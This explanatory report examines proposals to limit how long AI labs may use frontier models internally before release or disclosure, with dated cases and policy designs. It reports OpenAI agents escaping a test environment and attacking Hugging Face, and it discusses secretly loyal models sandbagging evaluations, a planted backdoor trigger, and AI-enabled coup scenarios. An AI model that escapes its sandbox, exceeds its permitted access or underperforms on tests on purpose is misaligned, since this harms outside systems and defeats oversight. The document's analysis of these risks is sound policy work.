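# Time limits on keeping frontier AI models internal before release or disclosure

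## What is a limit on internal use, and what is it meant to prevent?

A limit on internal use, or release limit, is a proposed rule that would restrict how long AI companies, commonly called labs, can use a new frontier model internally before releasing or disclosing it. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. When the period ended, the lab would have to release the model to the public, share it with named outsiders, or at least disclose that it exists and what it can do. Supporters mainly fear what a small group could do with a long private lead in AI. They also point out that outsiders cannot look for faults in a model they have never seen.

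### From training to general release

A lab first trains a frontier model for weeks or months, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. During this training run, only the researchers in charge can use the model, usually as snapshots saved partway through. The lab then trains the model further to follow instructions, and specialist teams test it, sometimes with a few outside evaluators.

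The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab makes the model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The definition depends only on who has access, so a model that writes the lab's code and one that drafts its legal memos are both internally deployed. Read literally, the definition also covers the handful of testers who had the model earlier. Any rule with a deadline therefore has to specify which event starts the time limit.

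A lab's staff may be using a model widely before any outsider has finished testing it. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked labs whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal deployment. One lab said before, another said after, and another said that only some of the tests had come first.

Staff also tend to get a different model from the one customers will get. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that insiders may use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's safety filters. Internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to the lab's training infrastructure, its security controls and the weights of other models. The work that matters most here is work that materially shapes the lab's own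 research and infrastructure, from generating training data to evaluating models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls these "privileged tasks".

General release makes the model available to the public, usually as a paid service and sometimes as downloadable weights. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, estimates that fine-tuning a model for public use takes weeks of staff time. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that release also requires misuse filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies and lawyers. Some delay is therefore ordinary product development. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. Some models are never released. One researcher interviewed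 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to keep their largest models internal and sell cheaper, distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a lab uses internally and the best model the public can use. It can be measured in time or in capability. A long gap in time can be a small gap in capability, or the reverse.

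### The insider-advantage argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives one reason to worry about the gap between a model's internal use and its release. It examines how a small group, or one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. Exclusive access to the best AI is one of the three risk factors it describes, alongside AI systems openly loyal to a leader and AI systems with hidden loyalties.

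The argument for a limit starts with AI that outperforms top human experts at strategic planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons development, and that a lab can run in enormous numbers. In the argument's estimate, the largest AI company might command about 10²³ arithmetic operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched people operation for operation, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent workers, day and night.

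That alone would not let anyone seize a country, Davidson and his co-authors reason, because if everybody had such systems, different groups could still keep one another in check. The danger comes from unequal access, and they expect access to narrow both across labs and within them. Fewer labs will be able to stay at the frontier as training runs pass a billion dollars each, and a government might merge those that remain into one project. Within each lab, many employees now need the best model to do their jobs. Once AI can do the research, the lab will no longer need those employees, and executives may be the only people left with full access.

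Outsiders might not know what a company's internal models can do. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues found no requirement to disclose publicly the capabilities of internally deployed models. They add that a model secretly loyal to a few people could underperform on tests when those people told it to. People who do not know that a capability exists cannot organise against its misuse or build a defence.

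The last step makes the lead grow. A model that is good at AI research helps its owner build a better model, which helps build the next, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a lab four months ahead of its rivals would lead them by roughly the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay coherent for a page, and ChatGPT.

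The early steps of this argument are the best supported, since labs do use models before the public gets them and staff do work with fewer restrictions. The compounding step is one author's forecast about a condition that the field had not reached by late 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successors without human intervention, though it might be able to soon. The narrowing of the field is also open to dispute. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. They think these trends are weaker than the ones pushing towards concentration, which may be right but is a judgement call.

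The best evidence on whether labs will keep their research models internal is opinion. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected labs to hold such models back and a fifth expected public release. Others pointed to pressures against holding models back, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting. Patel thinks the revenue motive will fade because a lab that believes it is close to superintelligence will see little profit in selling its current model and will be reluctant to take engineers off research to prepare the release.

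A private lead can also do harm in less extreme ways than a coup. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, a 2026 essay, argues that a lab with the best coding model can use it to overtake rivals in every other field, so the rivals feel compelled to race for the same advantage, whatever they think of the risks. The essay also traces a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to a "research-only" model that OpenAI had deployed internally. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) likewise links hacks by escaped OpenAI agents in part to a secret, unreleased model. Outside testers might have caught the fault earlier, though no one can show that they would have. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand and react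 to the technology, because the public sees only older models.

### Release, sharing and declaration

A limit on internal use has to specify what the lab must do when the period ends, and the possible duties differ greatly in what outsiders would get.

General release gives outsiders the most access. Anyone who can pay may use the model, so rivals can match some of what insiders do with it and independent researchers can look for faults. But a duty to release achieves little unless the released model is about as good as the one the staff have. Enforcing the duty therefore requires a finding of capability equivalence, meaning that the two models perform alike, within a stated margin, under stated test conditions.

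Named-party access opens the model only to listed outsiders, such as auditors, rival labs or legislators. The essay on internal model transparency proposes a strict form, in which a lab that deploys a model internally must immediately give researchers at other labs access to it. Its author concedes that this would probably speed up AI progress in the short run by helping lagging firms compete again. A milder form relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. They can check what the lab is doing but can't use the model for their own work.

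In a declaration, the lab tells a regulator or the public that the model exists and what it can do, but doesn't give them access to it. Deadlines for declarations can be short. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that labs report on how far AI has automated their research and on human oversight of that work. Labs would also have to report any material change within four business days of the change, whether or not they have a new model.

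A declaration addresses the secrecy behind insider advantage but leaves access unequal. Giving named parties access creates some counterweights if they include people with the means and motive to resist. General release spreads capability most widely, including capability that a government may not want spread. Davidson and colleagues recommend different access for different capabilities. They would share strategic ability widely, give hacking ability first to the people who defend critical systems, have several government bodies oversee military ability, and make sure that employees and auditors have the AI-research ability. Their recommendations cover who should have access but set no deadline for labs to grant it, which a release limit would add.

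### Two clocks

A release limit sets the maximum time a lab may keep a model to itself. On 24 November 2026, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Jacob Brinton proposed that labs be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. This amounts to a limit of zero days for that one purpose. A lab could still hold a model back for as long as it liked, provided it didn't use the model for that work.

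A waiting period bars a lab from using a new model for a stated purpose until a minimum time after training. Amodei proposed one on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

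Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and deploys it internally the same day. A 90-day release limit starting that day would require the lab to release the model by 1 April, but staff could use it to design its successor immediately. A 60-day waiting period would prevent that research use until 2 March, but would never require the lab to release the model. Under both rules, the lab could still build on the model for 30 days, from 2 March to 1 April, before the public had access to it.

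Patel, writing on 2 December, would close that window by barring any model from helping to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. If the lab in the example released its model on 1 March, its researchers could start using it for that work on 30 May. The lab could delay release for as long as it wanted, but its researchers would have to wait correspondingly longer.

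The two time limits also address different steps of the insider-advantage argument. Amodei's 60-day wait slows the loop in which a model helps build the next one, but it covers only that use. It would still allow an executive to ask the model for political strategy or have it look for weaknesses in a rival's network. The federal framework that Fortune described in August 2026 was reportedly broader, and included a 30-day government review during which a lab's own employees would have only limited access to the model.

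### What an obeyed limit leaves in place

A release limit caps how long a lab's staff have a given model to themselves, but a lab that follows it exactly still stays ahead of the public, because by the release date it may well be using a newer model. If a lab improves its models steadily and always takes the full period allowed, the public has roughly what the staff had one period earlier. The gap in capability then equals the rate of progress multiplied by the length of the limit.

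A fixed time limit allows a larger gap between internal and public models as progress speeds up. Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months is nine times the recent rate. At that pace, a lab could comply fully with a 90-day limit and still leave the public about 27 months behind, measured at the recent rate of progress.

Users with access to the same model are still not equal. The public version comes with filters, and Patel would even let it refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to speed up their own. Insiders can also direct the lab's computing power, which a customer with a monthly subscription cannot do. OpenAI's o1 model went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it had more computing power for each problem. Davidson and colleagues cite this result to show how much an executive could gain by directing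 more of a lab's chips to a favoured project. The lab also keeps the results of anything it did with the model before the deadline, including any successor it trained.

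## How long do labs keep models to themselves now?

In cases with usable dates, the public has waited between a couple of weeks and about seven months for models that a lab's staff already had. Most of these figures are minimums, because labs seldom publish the day staff first use a new model. Anthropic did publish it for Claude Mythos Preview, so that case is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

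### Claude Mythos Preview

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. The company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before giving staff general access, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that came with the model. This was Anthropic's first such review, and the company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026.

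Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later, and said it would not release it generally. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and only for cybersecurity work. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported roughly 50 partners in June. Some outsiders had the model before the announcement, because Anthropic had given it to external testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Staff alone therefore had the model for somewhat less than six weeks.

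In late June, *Beware delaying public deployment* counted four months of internal use of Mythos Preview without a public release and argued that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. Anthropic had already launched a successor on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic has never released Mythos Preview to the public, and its *Model deprecations* lists the model as deprecated from 9 June, meaning that it still works but the company no longer recommends it.

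If Fable 5 counts as the release, the public waited 105 days from first internal use. Otherwise, the wait has passed nine months and will probably never end. Counting Fable 5 seems fair for most tasks, since Anthropic called the new model its most capable yet and Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the safeguards don't intervene. It seems less fair for hacking, because Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and so does only about as well as that model on hacking tests. The safeguards also cover requests about building frontier AI models, the use that matters most to a lab trying to stay ahead.

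Anthropic spent part of the 105 days building those safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient less than three months earlier. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch. This is some evidence that the delay was spent on real work rather than hoarding. It also suggests that the length of such a delay depends partly on how many people a lab is willing to assign.

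The public then lost access to Fable 5 three days after getting it. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for all users, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. In the 127 days since staff first had Mythos Preview, the public had been able to use a model of that class for about three days.

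Anthropic's customers did get better models in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough measure of how far behind they were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best Anthropic model on sale in February, scores 155.6. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scores 158.3, and Fable 5 scores 161.0. If Fable 5 is a fair proxy for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff had a model about five points better than the best one customers could buy in February, and about three points better by the end of May.

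A lab's lead over the public can be much shorter than the time it keeps a model from its own customers, because people can also buy from other labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on sale from 23 April, scores 161.3. By this measure, anyone willing to pay OpenAI could use a model as good as Anthropic's internal one 58 days after Anthropic's staff could. The comparison is loose, because each score has an uncertainty range of about eleven points and an overall score doesn't show a lead in hacking.

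### Other dated cases

The table below compares this case with five others. "By" marks the latest possible date for an event, which may have happened much earlier. The third column leaves out people who had access only to test the model.

| Model | First internal use | First outside access | General release | Internal use before general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 (end of training) | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | about 7 months |
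| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | none; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | 105 days, if Fable 5 counts |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | by 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | unclear |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | by 1 July 2026 | around 1 July 2026 | by 22 July 2026 | unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | by 1 August 2026 | by 8 September 2026 | by 8 September 2026 | at least 5 weeks |
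| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | by 28 October 2026 | week of 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | at least 13 days |

GPT-4 is the main historical case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it in March 2023. The end of training is the closest public date to the model's first internal use. Microsoft confirmed on release day that its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, so some outsiders had already been using the model without knowing it.

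In 2022, OpenAI could risk holding GPT-4 back for seven months because its rivals were far behind. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lab that held back a finished model for seven months in 2026 would risk a competitor selling something better first. That pressure probably shortens waits, though only for models that a lab wants to sell.

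Gemini 4 Carbon has the shortest figure in the table, but its 13 days mostly measure a period of named-party access. Google announced the model on 28 October 2026 and opened it that week to a group of cybersecurity defenders, with no date for anyone else, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), though consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The figure excludes any time before the announcement when only Google's staff had the model. Google had announced its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, just two weeks before Carbon. Since a frontier training run takes weeks or months, Carbon was probably well advanced inside the company when Argon was its newest public model.

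Some delays come from government requests rather than a lab's own choice. Sobhan also reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as newly released on 22 July. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. When Google announced Carbon, it said that it was taking part. The public may now get a model only after staff, government testers and vetted companies.

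### Models that remain internal

Labs sometimes reveal an unreleased model by announcing its results. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) reports that all ten had been open for a decade or more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public about five weeks later, in the same week that Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026).

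About four weeks after that, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a newer, unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Running the model on so many problems and preparing the manuscripts takes time, so staff must have had it before 6 October, and possibly before the public had GPT-6 Astra.

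Anthropic did something similar on 2 December, when it posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Anthropic's newest public model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, was 23 days old. The internal model may not be publicly available for some time, since Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models.

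These results prove that the models exist and are very good at mathematics, but they are weaker evidence of how far the models are ahead of public ones. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew whether Astra was a big jump over the best public models in mathematics. The tokens needed to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results did not depend on a budget that only a lab could afford. To find out how far ahead Astra is, someone would have to give a public model the same problems and the same budget and count how many it solves.

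### The attack on Hugging Face

A more alarming disclosure came in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, saying that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but that it did not know which model powered it. It later learned a great deal about what the attacker had done by reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events.

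The following week, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's later investigation found that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI said the models had been trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations.

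Hugging Face's business is AI models, and it had the attacker's traces on its own machines, yet it could not identify the model. Other outsiders had even less evidence. If the model's existence had been publicly declared, Hugging Face might have learned that a model with this level of hacking ability was already running somewhere, though not who was attacking it. That is useful to know when deciding how much to spend on defence.

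The labels that OpenAI and reporters used for the model also changed, from a "pre-release" model in July to an internal-only research model by late August, which suggests that no release was planned. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a lab can change its plans or sell a later version under another name. But a rule covering only models intended for release would have been hard to apply here, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI intended to release the model.

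On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, but Axios reported warning signs from weeks before the breach. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account for that earlier period.

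### How often labs release new models

The pace of public releases is much easier to measure than internal use. In June, R&D World reported that, by one tracker's count, the median gap between one leading lab's frontier releases had been 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. The article named neither the tracker nor the lab.

Epoch AI's release dates suggest that the lab was OpenAI. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. These releases were 56, 28 and 49 days apart, a median of 49. The match depends on counting the interval that began in December and leaving out smaller and "Pro" versions. Anthropic's Opus models came out 73, 70 and 42 days apart between November 2025 and May 2026, a median of 70. The 49-day figure is therefore plausible for one lab over a few months, but it isn't an industry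 average.

The gap between frontier releases also depends on which models count as frontier. Anthropic's list of models implies that Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and that Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1. Including the company's Opus releases over the same period lowers the median gap to 42 days.

These intervals don't measure how long staff had each model before its release. A lab can release a model every seven weeks and still hold each one for half a year, if several are waiting at once. If releases come at a steady rate, the number of models waiting is the holding time divided by the release interval. A lab that held each model for 105 days, as in the Mythos case, and released one every 49 days would have about two models in internal use but not yet public.

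### What outsiders cannot date

Of the six starting dates in the table, only the one for Mythos Preview is an exact date of internal use. It is the date Anthropic first made an early version widely available to staff, so the researchers who trained and reviewed the model had it sooner. Partners received a later version in April.

The table's five-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because outsiders cannot be sure which internal model became the public one. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident mentions another internal model from the Astra family in a test run, which might have been an early version of GPT-6 Astra or a separate model that OpenAI never intended to sell. If it was an early version, the figure is too low, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

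A start date would also reveal little about how much a lab gained from its model. Ten people trying out a model for three months gain far less than a research department running thousands of copies. Outsiders would need to know how many staff had access, how much computing power they used and whether the model was used to develop its successor.

The known cases are also not a fair sample, because they come from product launches, announcements of impressive results and one serious accident. Labs have commercial reasons to announce a model that they are about to sell or that has just solved a famous problem, but no such reason to announce one they plan to keep for their own research. If a lab quietly used a strong model for a year without an accident, that case would not appear in the table. Maheshwari and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use as normal before a possible release,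 which fits the table, but they too stress how little outsiders can see.

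## What would a lab have to do when the time runs out?

The strictest proposal would require a lab to release a model to the public as soon as any of its staff have access to it. Other proposals would require the lab to give access only to rival labs, or to selected researchers and officials. The weakest would require only a smaller version of the model or a report about it.

### Public access from the first day

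Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has suggested that if any employee can use a model, the public must be able to use it too. The lab would offer it through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model while the weights stay with the lab. Kokotajlo wants it to be obvious to everyone if an "intelligence explosion" begins, meaning a burst of very rapid progress once AI takes over AI research. He also wants to stop a single company from gathering too much power.

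This rule would reduce insider advantage more than any other, because staff could never build a successor with a tool that outsiders lacked. But insiders would still control the lab's chips and use the model at cost, while customers paid the market price.

For most models, the duty would push labs to do what they already want to do. The policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out in June 2026 that labs recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026). Every week of delay therefore costs them money. The duty would matter most for models that a lab never plans to sell, such as the research-only model behind the Hugging Face attack.

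A release duty would also have to stop labs from turning away particular customers. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Other customers could still buy access. If a lab may refuse its competitors, "public" access can exclude the firms best able to match its work.

Kokotajlo's rule would give the public a model before the lab had tested it properly. Under the rule, Claude Mythos Preview would have been released on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff got it. Attackers would then have had it six weeks before the defenders in Project Glasswing actually received it. Most other proposals avoid this problem by limiting who gets access.

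### Sharing with rival labs

Internal model transparency, a 2026 proposal, also sets a limit of zero days. A lab would have to let researchers at rival labs use its internal models, but could keep the weights, training methods and data to itself. The main hope is to weaken the motive for automating AI research, with a check on concentrated power as a further benefit.

The argument starts with Google DeepMind concentrating on science and Anthropic on coding, so Gemini earns an A for scientific research but a B− for coding. Anthropic gets Claude up to an A− in coding, then uses that model to build another Claude with an A+ in science. DeepMind falls behind in its own speciality because Anthropic had better research tools. Any lab that declines to automate its research can expect to be overtaken in the same way.

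Now suppose Anthropic must serve its internal Claude to DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers can use the same coding tool, and they may also have something Anthropic lacks, such as better data on scientific tasks. They then build the better science model with the help of Anthropic's coding work, and Anthropic gains nothing from DeepMind's data in return. The author concludes that labs would invest much less in frontier coding ability and let others supply it.

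Invented numbers help to test this conclusion. Suppose a lab's quarterly scientific progress equals its research speed times its data quality. Both labs start with a speed of 1, which a better coding model raises to 3. Anthropic's data quality is 1 and DeepMind's is 2.

| Who builds the better coding model | Progress if the builder keeps it | Progress if the builder must share it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | Anthropic 1, DeepMind 2 | Anthropic 1, DeepMind 2 |
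| Anthropic | Anthropic 3, DeepMind 2 | Anthropic 3, DeepMind 6 |
| DeepMind | Anthropic 1, DeepMind 6 | Anthropic 3, DeepMind 6 |

If Anthropic must share the model, it would do better competitively not to build it. Building the model would take Anthropic from 1 behind to 1 ahead if it could keep the model, but to 3 behind if it had to share it.

DeepMind still has a reason to build the model if it must share it, though a weaker one. Building the model raises its lead from 1 to 5 if it can keep the model, and from 1 to 3 if it must share. A shared tool is most useful to the lab with the best data or the most chips to use it on, so that lab can still gain from automating research. DeepMind would rather have Anthropic pay for the work, but Anthropic has no competitive reason to do so, so DeepMind will build the model itself if a larger lead is worth the cost.

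The result changes again if the labs are racing to a fixed goal. Suppose the goal takes 12 units of progress. At the original speed, DeepMind reaches it in 6 quarters and Anthropic in 12. With the shared tool, they take 2 and 4 quarters, so DeepMind's lead falls from 6 quarters to 2. A lab that cares about how long it will be the only one to have reached the goal would have a reason not to build the tool, even with the better data. The proposal therefore works well against a lab whose main strength is coding, and less predictably against one that is strong in everything.

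The table also suggests how much sharing might speed up AI progress in the short run, a drawback the author concedes. If Anthropic builds the tool, the two labs together make 5 units of progress a quarter when it keeps the tool to itself and 9 when it shares it. If neither lab builds the tool because of the rule, they make 3. The rule could therefore slow AI down or speed it up, depending on how strongly labs respond to the changed incentive, which nobody has tested. The author also warns that a deliberate slowdown is easier to arrange among fewer labs.

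The author acknowledges that labs have other reasons to build good coding models. Such models earn a lot of money, and the author cites Anthropic's revenue growth as an example. A lab that shared a model with rivals could still sell it to everyone else, so the rule would weaken only one of several motives.

Enforcement looks simpler than for many AI rules, because a regulator would only have to check that other labs could use whatever the lab's own researchers were using. It wouldn't have to judge whether a model was dangerous or inspect data centres. Even so, the author thinks checking any rule on internal models would take much more technical capacity than the US government has. The government would also have to decide which firms belong on the list, and prevent labs from serving weakened versions or charging prohibitive prices.

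A rule that covered only US labs would let Chinese labs keep automating their research in private. The author suggests extending the rule to China by agreement and expects China to accept, since sharing helps whoever is behind. For the same reason, the US would find such a deal hard to accept while its labs are ahead.

Internal model transparency would create strong counterweights to a single lab, because rival labs have the staff and chips to use what they receive. Their safety teams could also look for faults. But legislators, courts and the public would still have no access, so executives at several companies, rather than one, would hold the advantage.

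### Access for researchers and officials

Kokotajlo made a more limited proposal in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Labs would give at least ten thousand outside researchers API access to every model still in internal use. The researchers would look for faults and study alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) while the lab monitored what they did.

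Kokotajlo fears that unless labs open their models to outside researchers, a few dozen people inside a lab will have to work out whether a system more capable than any human can be trusted. He estimates that opening the models up would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. The range is a guess, but it is hard to dispute that there would be an increase. This kind of access does more to expose faults than to equalise power, since a researcher with permission to test a model can't use it to run a competing company or a political campaign.

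Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate this downside because the Chinese government would probably find out anyway. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison works better for declaring a model than for giving people access to it, because a spy who got hold of one of ten thousand accounts could use the model as well as learn that it exists.

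Davidson and colleagues would vary access by capability to balance two risks. They argue that the danger of a coup is greatest when only one actor has a dangerous capability, while the danger from terrorists and foreign adversaries grows as more people get it. They would share strategic ability widely but keep military ability under the oversight of several government bodies. If public access to strategic ability would cause serious misuse or disruption, they would still have labs give it to employees, board members, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties.

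A lab would first give access to its model's hacking ability to the people who defend critical systems, especially those in AI labs and the military. Several parties should watch what these defenders do, since someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of fixing it. Within labs, the defenders given access should not include executives or anyone else well placed to give a model hidden loyalties. Employees and auditors need access to the model's AI-research ability so that nobody can build a secretly loyal model that others can't detect.

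A general-purpose model has all of these abilities at once, so a lab can separate them only by filtering what each group of users may ask. Anthropic already does this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Project Glasswing is close to what Davidson and his co-authors recommend for hacking ability. Their advice on strategy is further from current practice. They want many people to have access to a model's skill at political planning, but a lab that held back a whole model because of its hacking ability would hold back that skill too.

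They also want labs to disclose who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power, including for models that never leave the lab. If publishing all of this would be dangerous, it should still reach many of the lab's employees, executive branch officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party. With this information, these people would have a chance to notice a coup in time, and access to the same capabilities would give them the means to resist it.

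Davidson and colleagues include only one deadline in their recommendations. They write in a footnote that outside evaluators should get internal-only models before the lab deploys them internally, in case the models are too dangerous to use at all.

### A small public copy

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labs keep their large models private but publish a small "analog" of each one. An analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, or weights, as the large model. The lab would train it on the same data and then distil the large model into it. Anyone could download the weights under a permissive licence, along with documentation of how the lab made the analog.

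The purpose is safety research. The argument is that researchers can develop a fix on a small model and transfer it to a large one. In one experiment cited as support, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the trigger. When they carried the adjustment over to a model with three billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%.

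That is a sixfold jump in size, and the largest among the cited transfers of this kind is eightfold. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its parent. The method may still work across a size difference that large, but these experiments don't show that it does.

The paper's estimate for the cost of an analog with eight billion parameters is $92,759, of which $70,053 pays for 5,700 chip-hours of training. That looks much too low for an analog of a current frontier model. ARI sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations of training. The smallest permitted analog, with 0.5% of the parameters and trained on the same data, would need about 0.5% of that, or 5 × 10²³ operations. If each chip performs 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 5,700 chip-hours supply about 1.6 × 10²², roughly a thirtieth of what is needed. At the same price per hour, training would cost about $2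 million for a 0.5% analog and $21 million for a 5% analog. A company that spends a billion dollars on a training run could still afford either.

An analog would do little to reduce insiders' advantage, because its makers intend it to be much weaker than the model the staff use. It might still help outsiders find a flaw that the larger model shares.

The deadline doesn't address internal use either. A lab would have to publish the analog one to three months after deploying the large model, but this duty applies only to labs that release a frontier model, so a lab that kept its best model for its own research wouldn't have to publish one. One suggested penalty, suspending a lab's future releases, could lengthen the time that only its staff had the newest model.

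### Declarations

The idea of mandatory disclosure is older than the current worry about unreleased models. In 2024, Kokotajlo and Ball jointly called on labs to disclose new capabilities. In a podcast episode about their proposals, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo urged people to think about who would control very capable AI and how they would use that power. Ball warned that any rule is likely to worsen the problem it addresses in some important way. For instance, a duty to disclose new capabilities could give a lab a reason to delay the tests that would reveal them.

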